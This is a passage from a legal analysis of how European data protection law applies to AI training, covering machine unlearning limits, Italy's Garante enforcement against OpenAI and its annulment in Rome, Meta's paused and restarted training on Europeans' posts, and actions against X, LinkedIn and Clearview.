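This last scenario seems to let a company keep the profits of an unlawful crawl if it anonymises the model well enough. In practice, a general-purpose chatbot can hardly meet the test for anonymity. The scenario is more realistic for narrow models, such as spam filters. Regulators can still act against the training. The EDPB refers to its full list of possible orders, which includes erasing the model, but a regulator would struggle to show that erasing a model that holds no personal data is proportionate.

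### What a regulator can order

A regulator can fine the company, limit its processing, or order it to erase the part of the dataset it processed unlawfully. If erasing only that part is not possible, the regulator can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The regulator does not need a complaint from Anna or Piotr to order the erasure of unlawfully processed data. Article 58 also lets it order a company to bring its processing into line with the GDPR in a specified way, which could mean retraining the model without the data concerned. The EDPB mentions retraining as something a regulator may take into account before deciding on harsher measures.

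Every order must be proportionate. The relevant factors include the gravity of the breach, the risk to data subjects, the amount of personal data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. Feasibility gives the largest developers an advantage, because the more a model cost to train, the easier it is to argue that deleting it would be excessive. A regulator could answer that a larger crawl also affects more people. National law may also matter. According to a footnote in the opinion, Italy's data protection code prohibits using data processed in breach of data protection rules.

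### Unlearning and filters

Retraining without Piotr's data is the only sure way to remove its effect on a model, but it is expensive. A typical machine unlearning method instead trains the finished model to predict the unwanted text less well while keeping it good at everything else. The EDPB describes such techniques cautiously, as ones that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data".

Tests suggest that unlearning methods mostly suppress information rather than remove it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, compressed unlearned models to 4-bit precision, a routine step that lets a model run on cheaper hardware. With unlearning methods designed to preserve general abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after compression. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods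 Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some of the supposedly deleted facts, then tested them on others that could not be deduced from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy.

Ordinary users of downloadable models routinely compress and fine-tune them, so under the legal test these are clearly means reasonably likely to be used. Unlearning that is undone by both therefore cannot make such a model anonymous. It can still help where the developer keeps control of the model, since users of a hosted chatbot cannot compress it. The developer also has to find Piotr's passage before unlearning it, which is no easier than finding it when he objects before training.

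The safeguards around hosted chatbots, including output filters, vary widely in quality, as the results for the four commercial systems show. A filter is also harder to build for people than for books, because it has to recognise Piotr when a user describes him without naming him, and it should not block answers about other people named Piotr Nowak.

Once a model is available for download, users can get round both measures, and an order to erase the model affects only the copies held by companies within the regulator's reach. The duty to tell recipients about an erasure helps little, because a developer that let people download its model anonymously does not know whom to tell.

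## Italy's case against OpenAI

Regulators have seldom used their enforcement powers against developers of generative AI. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used them twice against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and in November 2024 it fined the company €15 million. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

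### The emergency order

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023, a software bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some subscribers. The Garante learned of this from the press and opened an inquiry that soon extended far beyond the bug. On 30 March its president issued an urgent order that temporarily limited OpenAI's processing of personal data about people in Italy.

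The order rested on four findings, which Liguori and Foco summarise in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (2023). OpenAI had not informed the people whose data it collected. It had no proper legal basis for collecting and using personal data to train its algorithms. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI did not check its users' ages, although its terms limited the service to people aged 13 and over. The Garante could act alone because OpenAI did not yet have a recognised establishment in the EU. OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy, but this could not undo the training.

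### Conditions for ChatGPT's return

OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April, and the company asked the regulator to lift its order. In its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met seven conditions by 30 April, and set two more with later deadlines. Several of these conditions protected people who had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it trained its models, and give people a way to object to training and to have false statements about them corrected or deleted. By 15 May it also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante.

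The fifth condition required OpenAI to drop every reference to contract as a legal basis for training on users' data and to choose either consent or legitimate interest. In a letter of 6 April, OpenAI had referred to both legitimate interest and contract, in a way the Garante later called confused. The Garante gave no reasons for excluding contract, but the usual objection is that OpenAI can provide a chatbot to a user without training on that user's conversations.

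This condition covered only users' data, and the Garante named no basis for the data OpenAI had scraped from the web. But it ordered OpenAI to provide a tool that let non-users object to training, and the right to object exists only where a controller relies on legitimate interest or on a public-interest task. The order therefore made sense only if OpenAI relied on legitimate interest for scraped data too. The order did not amount to approval of that basis, and in a press release of 12 April, *ChatGPT*, the Garante reserved its power to check whichever basis OpenAI chose.

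OpenAI chose legitimate interest as its legal basis, and ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, as Chan reported in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands* (2023). The Garante acknowledged the progress but said its inquiry would continue, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

OpenAI later confirmed that it gave non-users a way to opt out only after the Garante intervened. It also told the Garante that when it grants a deletion request, it keeps the data out of ChatGPT's responses and future model training. On its public page about such requests, OpenAI promises only to keep the data out of responses.

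### What the Garante found about the legal basis

The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024 and heard OpenAI in April. It gave its reasons in the *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), usually called decision 755.

OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large free archive of web pages. It said it could not exclude personal information in advance, because a model needs it to learn how language works and to understand users' questions. It also said that, as a safeguard for ordinary people, its models learned only from information that appeared several times on the web. If so, Anna Kowalska's single forum post would have had little effect on ChatGPT. But OpenAI called this method deduplication, which normally means deleting repeated text, so it is unclear what the company did.

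The Garante examined whether OpenAI had chosen a legal basis before it began processing personal data. OpenAI and its lawyers started documenting their assessment of legitimate interest on 11 January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and finished a first draft on 24 February. A separate assessment that the Garante received in November 2023 was undated. On 14 March 2023, OpenAI also added a reference in its privacy policy to its legitimate interests in developing its services. The Garante considered this reference too late and too unclear.

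OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview and that the GDPR began to apply only once people in the EU had discovered the service and started using it. The Garante replied that a company offers a service by its own action, regardless of when the public discovers it. In its view, ChatGPT was on offer in the EU from the first day because it was a free, easy-to-use website that people there could reach.

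The Garante concluded that OpenAI could not show that it had identified a legal basis before it began processing personal data for training, in breach of Article 6 and the duty to demonstrate compliance in Article 5(2). It expressly left aside whether legitimate interest was a suitable basis for either users' or non-users' data, because relying on an unsuitable basis would be a continuing infringement and therefore a matter for Ireland's DPC, OpenAI's lead authority since February 2024. The Garante sent the file to the DPC.

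The Garante's public statement was less precise. Reuters' *Italy fines OpenAI 15 million euros over privacy rules breach* (2024) quoted the regulator as saying that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis", which readers could easily take to mean that no legal basis was available.

When the Garante assessed how serious the infringements were, it described non-users' expectations about training as "practically nonexistent". It gave little weight to OpenAI's research papers and blog posts, because ordinary people had no reason to read them. A regulator that shared this view would have a strong argument, at the balancing step of the legitimate interest test, against any developer that scraped the web before ChatGPT became famous.

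Whether a missing document breaches Article 6 is debatable, because the article requires a legal basis to apply, and one could apply even if nobody had written it down. The Garante's best answer was the practical point that people cannot know they may object to a company's legitimate interests if the company has not told them about those interests.

The decision also leaves unclear whether a developer with no business in Europe needs a legal basis when it crawls the web or only when it releases a product there. In its charges, the Garante had written that training began well before ChatGPT's launch, but in its findings it treated the processing as beginning on launch day. OpenAI said it had collected the web data before ChatGPT was available in the EU, when in its view the GDPR did not apply.

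### How the fine was made up

The Garante found five infringements and gave each a date on which it was complete. Those dates became important in court.

| Infringement | Complete on | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| No legal basis identified before processing began | 30 November 2022 | €9,000,000 for these three together |
| Inadequate information for users and non-users | 30 November 2022 | (included above) |
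| No age checks | 30 November 2022 | (included above) |
| Failure to notify the Garante of the March 2023 data breach | 23 March 2023 | €320,000 |
| Failure to carry out the information campaign as ordered | 15 May 2023 | €5,680,000 |

The Garante treated the first three violations as a single course of conduct and considered the lack of information the most serious, so it set no separate fine for the missing legal basis. More than a third of the total fine was for OpenAI's handling of the campaign. OpenAI had arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and placed notices in two papers without first agreeing the content with the Garante.

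The fines totalled about 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 worldwide turnover of roughly €948 million. The Garante counted 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, but thought the infringements might affect everyone in the country who had public information about them online. It also ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and on the internet. Garante privacy (2024) announced the decision on 20 December, three days after the EDPB adopted its opinion on AI models. OpenAI could have settled by paying half the fines within 60 days, but it went to court.

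### The judgment of the Court of Rome

In March 2025 Rome's court of first instance suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). On 18 March 2026 it annulled decision 755 entirely (case R.G. 4785/2025, judgment no. 4153/2026). The judge, Damiana Colla, accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, that the Garante was no longer competent, and did not examine the rest.

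OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and the DPC formally recognised it as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. From that date the DPC was the lead authority. The Garante had opened its formal proceedings three weeks before that date and issued the fine more than eight months after it.

The GDPR has no rule for when a company acquires a lead authority in the middle of a case. Under the EDPB's Opinion 8/2019, which France and Sweden had requested, the case passes to the new lead authority if no final decision has been made. The court acknowledged that the opinion is not binding law, but followed it as an authoritative guide. On this view, the Garante was entitled to open the case in January 2024 but should have handed it over in February.

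The Garante sent part of the case to the Irish data protection authority. This part covered whether legitimate interest was a suitable legal basis and the complaint that ChatGPT gives false information about people, both of which the Garante regarded as continuing infringements. It kept the infringements it considered complete before 15 February 2024, citing a paragraph in which the EDPB writes that its opinion mainly concerns infringements that continue or recur.

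The court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only" and that the Garante's distinction had no basis in law. It said the distinction would require a court to examine the nature of each infringement, which is part of the merits, before deciding which authority could act. One case could then be split between two authorities. The Garante also argued that competence depends on the rules in force at the time of an infringement. The court answered that only the facts had changed, not the rules. It added that other national authorities investigating OpenAI had sent their files to Dublin.

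### Arguments for and against the reasoning

The court has a strong point about certainty, and the Garante's own decision illustrates the problem. The Garante classified the missing legal basis as an infringement that was complete on launch day. When it calculated the fine, however, it treated the same infringement as lasting four months, from the launch to the emergency order. Either way, the infringement was over by February 2024, but a company could argue for years about a distinction that the regulator did not apply consistently.

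The Garante's position has more support than the court acknowledged. In the paragraph that contains "mainly", the EDPB also writes that infringements must extend over time for a change of establishment to occur. The court took this as a remark about which cases are more common, but it could equally limit the opinion's scope. The opinion would then not cover an infringement that ended before the company moved.

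The EDPB's taskforce on ChatGPT seems to have made the same distinction as the Garante. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a footnote in the taskforce's May 2024 report called for the transfer of pending cases about infringements of a "continuing or continuous nature". The court did not discuss that footnote or refer the question to the CJEU.

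The court also cited two rulings of Italy's Court of Cassation, in which the Garante's power to impose penalties depended on a company or a stable organisation in Italy. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) therefore places the judgment in a consistent line of case law, while conceding that the Garante's position had some internal logic. The rulings are weak support for the judgment, because if the Garante could penalise only companies with a presence in Italy, it could never have penalised OpenAI, yet the court accepted that it had lawfully opened the case.

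### What has happened since

OpenAI won the case, but only on competence. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga noted that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the law, as PPC Land reports in *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), published by WSGR, a law firm that represents OpenAI, presents the judgment as a victory.

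An appeal would go straight to the Court of Cassation, because there is no intermediate appeal from a tribunal's ruling on a Garante decision. The court heard a case about another of the Garante's penalties by that route in June (Corte di Cassazione, 2026). In March the Garante said that it could not decide whether to appeal until it had read the tribunal's reasoning, which became public on 28 May. No appeal appears to have been reported since then. The Garante states on its web page for the *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* that it has removed the text "temporarily", which suggests that it may not regard the matter as closed.

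The DPC has probably been responsible for the most important question, whether legitimate interest can support ChatGPT's training, since the Garante sent it the file in November 2024. In June 2026 ADVANT Nctm said the DPC would "presumably" take up the remaining allegations too. The DPC does not seem to have published a decision on any of these issues. Under the EDPB's opinion, it can use the evidence that the Garante collected.

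### Choosing a regulator

The judgment gives an AI company good reason to open an EU office early and choose the country carefully, because cases under way in other countries then move to its lead authority unless they have reached a final decision. ADVANT Nctm calls the choice of country "a strategic lever for risk management". The Garante took 19 months to go from its emergency order to a fine, and on the court's reading it could have lost the case to another authority at any point in that time.

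PPC Land (2026) notes that OpenAI set up its Irish subsidiary four days after the bug that started the investigation, but also that the court made no finding about the company's motives. OpenAI had told the Garante that it was already preparing the subsidiary before the incident. Four days is a short time to plan and register a company, so the timing is weak evidence that OpenAI did so in response to the bug.

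Critics worry mainly about which authority ends up handling cases. PPC Land mentions the DPC's reputation for slow enforcement and cites noyb's figure that companies had paid only 0.6% of the fines the DPC had imposed on large technology firms. Many of those fines were under appeal, so the figure is less damning than it looks. Other authorities also keep some influence over the DPC's decisions. When they objected that its proposed fine for WhatsApp was too low, the EDPB required a higher one, and the DPC fined the company €225 million in 2021.

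The Garante can object only once the DPC, as lead authority, has produced a draft decision on ChatGPT. Until then, the Garante can do little beyond taking short-lived emergency measures.

### The Garante's other measures on generative AI

The Garante has also advised website operators on scraping, in an information note issued with its *Provvedimento del 20 maggio 2024* (2024). It suggested placing personal data in areas that require registration, prohibiting scraping in the terms of service, watching for unusual traffic, and restricting crawlers through measures such as robots.txt. The Garante left operators to decide whether to adopt these measures and added that anyone who scrapes still needs a suitable legal basis. The EDPB's 2026 draft gives the advice more force, because developers that ignore a site's barriers would breach data minimisation.

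On 30 January 2025 the Garante blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, as Chiara (2025) notes in a report on decision 755. The companies behind DeepSeek had replied that they did not operate in Italy and European law did not apply to them. The ban was still in place in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. The judgment in OpenAI's case does not threaten the ban as long as DeepSeek has no establishment in the EU.

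The third case concerns Replika, a companion chatbot made by the American company Luka. The Garante restricted the chatbot in February 2023, almost two months before it acted against OpenAI. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had not identified a legal basis for its processing by the date of the restriction, had informed users poorly and had not checked their ages. It also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trains its model.

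### Has any fine survived?

Cross-Border Data Forum sums up enforcement against generative AI in Europe as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". The accompanying text more precisely describes decision 755 as the only final decision about the period when generative AI reached the public, and reports that no other authority has published a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT.

The claim that no European fine on generative AI has survived was accurate for ChatGPT when it appeared in March 2026, but it is wrong as a general claim if the Replika fine still stands. That fine is hard to exclude because of its timing, since it concerned the conduct of Replika's developer, Luka, up to 2 February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch. The judgment in OpenAI's case would help Luka only if Luka had also acquired a lead authority elsewhere before the Garante reached its decision. The large fines on Clearview,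 a face-search company, do not count because its product is not generative AI.

Fines are also an incomplete measure of what regulators have achieved. Cross-Border Data Forum itself credits the 2023 emergency order with prompting a new privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age checks within weeks. A fine would matter more as a precedent on whether legitimate interest can justify scraping, but the Garante's two fines would not have set one even if both had survived. In each case the regulator penalised a company for having no legal basis, so it never had to apply the three-step test.

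## Meta's pause and restart in Europe

In May 2025, a German court applied the three-step test to AI training after a consumer association tried to stop Meta from training its models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. These posts are first-party data because Meta's own users put them on its platforms.

The case still raises the same questions as scraping, because many posts describe people who never signed up. Suppose a cycling club posts a photo of Piotr Nowak on its public Facebook page, wishing him well after his diagnosis of multiple sclerosis. Piotr has no Facebook account, so Meta does not notify him. If Meta trains on the page, it uses his face and his health data, although he never accepted its terms of service.

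### From the 2024 plan to the start of training

In March 2024, Meta told Ireland's DPC, its lead authority, that it wanted to train its language model on European adults' public posts. The plan covered photos, captions and posts from Facebook, Instagram and Threads, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta’s AI training model*, and users had until 26 June to opt out.

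On 6 June noyb complained to eleven national authorities. In the Belgian complaint, it alleged breaches of ten GDPR articles. It argued that Meta had no legitimate interest that outweighed its users' interests, and that the company wanted to irreversibly feed the data of more than 400 million people into "artificial intelligence" without defining what the technology was for.

Eight days later Meta paused. The Data Protection Commission's *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024) attributes the decision to "intensive engagement" between the two, while EDRi credits noyb's complaints. The DPC had been talking to Meta for three months by then, but the pause came so soon after the complaints that they probably mattered too. Meta said it was disappointed and could not launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe without local information.

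The DPC asked the EDPB for its opinion on AI models in September 2024. After the EDPB adopted the opinion in December, Meta brought a revised plan to the DPC, which consulted the other European authorities and made recommendations. On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that training would start on 27 May.

Opposition came from several countries. In a letter to Meta, Norway's consumer council, Forbrukerrådet (2025), argued that the reasoning in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* also applied to AI. In that case, the CJEU had held that users could not reasonably expect Facebook to use their data for personalised advertising without consent. Malta's regulator, the IDPC, doubted in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* that training was compatible with the purposes for which people had shared their posts. It also doubted that using all public content, regardless of relevance, respected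 data minimisation.

### The safeguards Meta added

The Data Protection Commission listed Meta's improvements on 21 May 2025, six days before training began. Meta had notified users in both years and given them longer to decide. It had made the objection form easier to use and kept it open for more than a year. It had also updated its training data filters, its removal of identifying details, its output filters, and its assessments of legitimate interest and risk.

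Only some of these measures count as mitigation under the EDPB's approach, which excludes anything the GDPR already requires. Meta had to assess the risks anyway, and a company that relies on legitimate interest has to accept objections. The DPC lists "ensuring" that the form works in the apps and in every European country, which suggests that it had not always worked there. The longer notice period and the freedom to object without giving reasons go beyond what the law requires.

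noyb held that no such improvement could be enough, because Meta should have asked for consent. In May 2025, it argued that Meta has enough users to learn Europe's languages from the 10% or more who might agree. It added that OpenAI and the French developer Mistral made better models without any social media data. Its founder, Max Schrems, accused regulators of staying silent on whether the training was lawful while telling users to protect themselves.

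### An urgent case with a low standard of proof

Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, applied for an injunction on 12 May. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne heard the case on 22 May and rejected the application the next day (case 15 UKl 2/25).

The court had eleven days and conducted a summary review, as German law requires in urgent cases. Meta had to show only that the training was more likely than not necessary. The judges noted that they could not refer questions to the CJEU in such a proceeding. The association could not appeal an urgent ruling to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, but it could still have brought full proceedings.

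The application covered only public posts by adults and institutions, not users' conversations with Meta's chatbot, which Meta also planned to use.

### The interest and the need for the data

Meta told the court that it wanted to offer an assistant that would answer questions in chats, help people plan holidays, draft texts and create images and audio, all adapted to regional customs. According to the ruling, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the judges found this clear and precise, and they considered the interest real and present because Meta was about to start. noyb's 2024 complaint that the purpose was undefined was much weaker by then.

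The description is incomplete, however, because the Hamburg Data Protection Authority states that Meta also uses the data to train Llama, its family of language models. Anyone can download these models, and Meta does not control what people do with them. CR-online (2025), the blog of a German journal on computer law, suspects that the judges were unaware of this because the ruling never mentions Llama. That suspicion goes too far, since the ruling records a remark by Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who took part in the hearing, that Meta was developing standalone models open to everyone. But the judges cited the remark when discussing users' expectations and ignored it when describing Meta's interest.

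The association disputed that the training was necessary, proposing that Meta use anonymised or synthetic data, or only conversations with its chatbot. It also argued that Meta had to show a need for each item of data. The judges replied that the EDPB had accepted legitimate interest as a possible basis for AI training, and that courts should not undo this by setting conditions nobody can meet. They found no sufficiently reliable alternative within the limits of an urgent case.

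The association's point is stronger if it concerns kinds of data, because no developer could justify millions of posts one by one. It is hard to see, for example, why an assistant that plans holidays needs photos of other people's children. The court answered that Meta removed identifying details, and it believed this also met the commissioner's concerns about number plates and credit card numbers. Meta removes details such as names, phone numbers and addresses but, according to heise online, does not obscure faces.

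Restricting training to chatbot conversations would not clearly have been milder, since people tell a chatbot things they would never post publicly. noyb's proposal to ask for consent was a better alternative. The court wrote elsewhere that developers often have little chance of obtaining consent with reasonable effort. That is true of scrapers, but Meta was contacting all its European users at the time. Meta could still argue that the people who agree would not be representative, or that their posts would be too few. Only Meta can test this, by comparing models trained on different amounts of data, and CR-online doubts that even Meta knew how much the posts would improve its model. The judges thought it at least more likely than not that Meta needed the posts for its regional adaptation.

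The court also considered whether Meta could have scraped the web instead. It found that this would not be a milder alternative because Meta's safeguards would not apply, so scraping would interfere far more with people's rights. Scrapers who cite the ruling in their favor therefore also have to address this passage.

### Expectations and the opt-out

The judges found that users should have expected AI training only for what they posted from 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's first announcement. Before that, many users did not know the term artificial intelligence or that such systems needed training on large amounts of data. A user who expected Meta to improve its products would not have expected AI training.

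The pause therefore helped Meta in court. The judges held that Meta's first announcement had made its intention clear, even though Meta had withdrawn it. Meta could so treat users as expecting the training when they posted during the following eleven months, although it had told them during that time that the plan was on hold. The Hamburg commissioner preferred 27 May 2025 as the date from which users had to expect the training.

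The court judged people's expectations as of when they posted, which would help Anna, whose forum post is older than any chatbot. But a social network collects a post when the user publishes it, so if the rule depends on the time of collection, the date could be later for a scraper. The court did add that AI companies' habit of taking data from the web does not affect what people can legitimately expect. The EDPB's 2026 draft is more favourable to developers because it accepts that people may have learned in recent years that others reuse what they post.

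For most of the posts, then, a main factor in the balancing step counted against Meta. The judges still let Meta's interest prevail because users could keep their posts out of the training by making them private or by objecting. They considered six weeks enough time to object and the form easy to use. The association reported cases in which objecting had failed, but the judges accepted Meta's sworn statement that the form worked apart from the usual errors. They also gave Meta's interest extra weight because the EU's AI Act aims to make Europe a leader in trustworthy AI.

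Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta’s AI training* (2025) finds this reasoning convincing. The best argument for it is that users who have read the notice and do nothing can hardly be surprised when training starts. But this applies only to users who read the notice, and no more than 40% of German users in noyb's survey remembered getting one. The court acknowledged that average users could barely understand the technical questions behind the decision, but said that anyone in doubt was free to object.

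The court considered only the training and its direct effects. It found later harms from the finished model, such as disinformation, too uncertain to count and left them to separate lawsuits. Because the posts were already public and searchable, it thought training was unlikely to make anyone lose a job or a friendship through new disclosure. It accepted that the model might memorise and repeat personal data, and that Meta could delete little of that data from the model afterwards. At the hearing, Meta promised to leave such data out of later training, so that the information would at least fade.

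### People without an account

The ruling is weakest on people who appear in other people's posts, and the court accepted most of the facts in their favour. Only the account holder can object or make such a post private. On the pages of schools, kindergartens, companies and fan groups, nobody can object at all. The judges recognised that these pages may show children, whose data weighs more heavily. They decided for Meta because they considered the remaining interference fairly minor, partly on the grounds that a fact found only once in a huge dataset will probably never appear in the model's output.

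That is probably right for the post about Piotr's illness, given what researchers have found about memorisation. It does not restore his control over the data. A widely shared post would also be a worse case.

The court agreed with the association that Meta's dataset would certainly contain special category data. It quoted the CJEU's passage on mixed datasets, under which one sensitive item can bring the whole set under the prohibition on processing such data. It applied the exception for data "manifestly made public" only to what users had posted about themselves, not about others.

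The judges then held that the prohibition does not apply to those other people until they ask Meta to remove their data. They based this on the CJEU's ruling on search engines, and distinguished the Facebook case because it concerned personalised advertising. They argued that applying Article 9 literally would make it impossible to train generative AI on large datasets in the EU. When lawmakers passed the AI Act, they knew that such training needs vast amounts of data and saw no need for a special exception, so the judges concluded that lawmakers must have assumed it was lawful.

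The association can object that silence in one law is weak evidence for an exception to another. The court itself noted earlier in the ruling that the AI Act in principle leaves the GDPR unaffected. Piotr also cannot ask Meta to remove a post he has never seen. The judges acknowledged their doubts and indicated that they would consider referring the question to the CJEU in full proceedings.

The association also relied on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that forbids the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without consent. The judges held that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one dataset does not count as combining data under the Act, because Meta does not link the same user's data across the two services.

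### Who was relying on whom

CR-online's account of the hearing relies on two unnamed attendees. They reported that the judges called Meta's plan a clear breach of the Digital Markets Act and suggested that Meta wait two or three months or start with only one platform. Meta refused, saying it could not train on one platform alone. The next day the court ruled for Meta on every point. CR-online's suggestion that the judges yielded to pressure is speculation, since judges may change their minds after a hearing.

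Its criticism of how the court used the DPC's position is better founded. The DPC had published its list of Meta's improvements the evening before the hearing. That statement did not declare the training lawful or analyse any article of the GDPR, and in it the DPC promised to keep assessing compliance. The court still considered its view consistent with the DPC's, noting that the DPC had not prohibited the training "so far" and wanted to watch the consequences first.

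Hamburg's data protection authority had meanwhile started an emergency procedure against Meta. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the authority gave Meta until 26 May to respond and intended to ban training on the data of people in Germany for at least three months. According to CR-online, the commissioner announced immediate measures in the courtroom but dropped them after the ruling. He thus deferred to a court that had relied on another regulator, which had not reached a decision. He had also moved away from his earlier view on whether the GDPR applies to language models.

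Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the ruling "unbelievable", heise online reports. Freshfields expects it to influence courts in other countries. Those courts can use it as a worked example, but it is a weak precedent because the court reviewed the facts only briefly and left the most contested point open.

### Schleswig and Amsterdam

On 27 June 2025, a month after training had begun, SOMI, a Dutch foundation, tried again to stop it. The Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected its application as inadmissible on 12 August, holding that SOMI had known of the plan since 14 April and had waited too long for the case to be urgent. CR-online objects that SOMI was challenging training already under way rather than the plan, and that Meta's explanations had kept changing.

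The two German rulings make it hard to bring an urgent challenge. In Cologne the association applied early, and the judges had to rely on limited evidence. SOMI applied after training had started, which was too late.

One user in the Netherlands had more success. On 19 June 2025 a court in Amsterdam prohibited Meta from using his data until the court decided the main case, in which he objects to Meta merging data from its services. Hogan Lovells' *User v. Meta Platforms (Rechtbank Amsterdam)* says the judge considered the matter urgent because Meta could not reverse the use of his data. The user had made his objection clear, and Meta had told the Dutch regulator that it would respect objections, so the judge could not see why it was resisting this one. The order protects one person and does not address whether the training was lawful, but it does show that courts can enforce an individual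 objection much more easily than a general ban.

The consumer association does not appear to have brought full proceedings against Meta's training by December 2026. noyb had threatened a class action, but none appears to have followed. noyb had estimated the damages at about €200 billion, or €500 for each of 400 million users. That estimate is based on every user claiming and winning, although the CJEU requires claimants to show actual damage.

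The DPC required a report from Meta by October 2025 but does not appear to have published it or any conclusions from it. Those at the Cologne hearing had understood that the DPC might open formal proceedings against Meta from that month, but it is not known to have announced any.

### X and LinkedIn

The DPC treated X, formerly Twitter, more harshly. X had begun using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI, without first giving all of them a chance to object. In August 2024 the DPC asked Ireland's High Court to stop the training. X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August, and the case ended on 4 September when X made that commitment permanent. That same day, the DPC asked the EDPB for its opinion.

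In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully trained Grok on Europeans' public posts. It does not appear to have issued a decision yet. The decision could be the DPC's first on legitimate interest for AI training, and the DPC is the lead authority for most of the large American platforms.

LinkedIn's approach was closer to Meta's. It discussed its plans with the DPC first, announced them in advance, and began training on European members' profiles and public posts on 3 November 2025, with a setting that let members object. How the DPC treats a company seems to depend mostly on whether the company consulted it before starting. This gives companies a good reason to consult, but a consultation produces no reasoned decision that Piotr could challenge in court.

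### What the pause changed

| | Plan of June 2024 | Training from May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 26 June 2024 | 27 May 2025 |
| Data | Posts, photos and captions from Facebook, Instagram and Threads | Adults' public posts, comments, photos and videos on Facebook and Instagram, from the opening of the account, and conversations with Meta's AI |
| Time to object before training | Until 26 June | About six weeks from the announcement, on top of the period since 2024 |
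| Objection form | Asked users to explain how the training affected them | Reasons optional; works in the apps and across Europe |
| Meta AI in Europe | Launch postponed | Available since March 2025 |

The pause gave users time and a better objection form, but it did much less to narrow the data Meta could use. An adult's public posts from fifteen years ago were still included unless the user acted. People who appear in other users' posts gained the least. Meta's form for non-users covers data from outside its platforms, so these people would have to persuade whoever posted about them to object or delete the post.

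Meta launched its AI chatbot in Europe during the pause, in March 2025, two months before it began training on European posts, according to RTÉ's *Meta AI introduces 'significant measures' to improve data protection*. It had claimed that it needed those posts before it could offer the assistant there. Meta could still argue that the posts would improve the assistant, but that is a weaker claim.

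## How other regulators have answered

The Cologne judges let Meta train on Europeans' posts because they considered the remaining harm fairly minor. Other authorities have stopped developers at an earlier step of the test, or applied laws that contain no legitimate interest basis. Their answers range from refusal to conditional acceptance. The firmest refusal concerns a company that scrapes images of faces.

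### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs from public websites and sells access to a search engine for faces. Its software converts each face into a code, called an embedding or vector, that it uses to recognise the same person in other pictures (Library of Congress, 2024). The database holds more than 30 billion photos, according to Hunton's *Dutch Regulator Fines Clearview AI 30.5 Million Euros*, and Clearview offers the service to law enforcement.

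The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Clearview €30.5 million in a decision dated 16 May 2024. It found that the company had no legal basis for processing the data of people in the Netherlands (EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*), neither consent nor legitimate interest (CAIDP's *Dutch Watchdog Fines Clearview AI € 30.5 Mio for Privacy Breach*). Fortune (2024) reports that Britain, France and Italy had already fined the company, with France imposing €20 million in 2022 and a further penalty in 2023.

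Clearview has hardly argued the merits. After the French fine, its chief executive said that EU privacy law did not apply because Clearview had no clients or premises in France. In the Netherlands, it could not appeal because it had not objected to the decision (JURIST, *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros*, 2024).

Developers of language models have good grounds for saying that their case is different from Clearview's. Suppose Clearview copied the cycling club's photo of Piotr Nowak, with the message about his multiple sclerosis. A police officer with a picture of an unknown man could use Clearview to find the page, and with it Piotr's name and illness. Clearview's product works only if it identifies him, so improving it increases the intrusion, whereas a chatbot company would lose nothing if its crawler missed him. Clearview also collects biometric data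 on purpose, so it could not use the EDPB's allowance for "incidental and residual" collection of special category data.

However, the two companies collect data in much the same way, so regulators can cite Clearview on notice and expectations even when they accept the rest of the distinction. A chatbot that named strangers in photos its users uploaded would also remove most of the distinction.

### The Netherlands and step one

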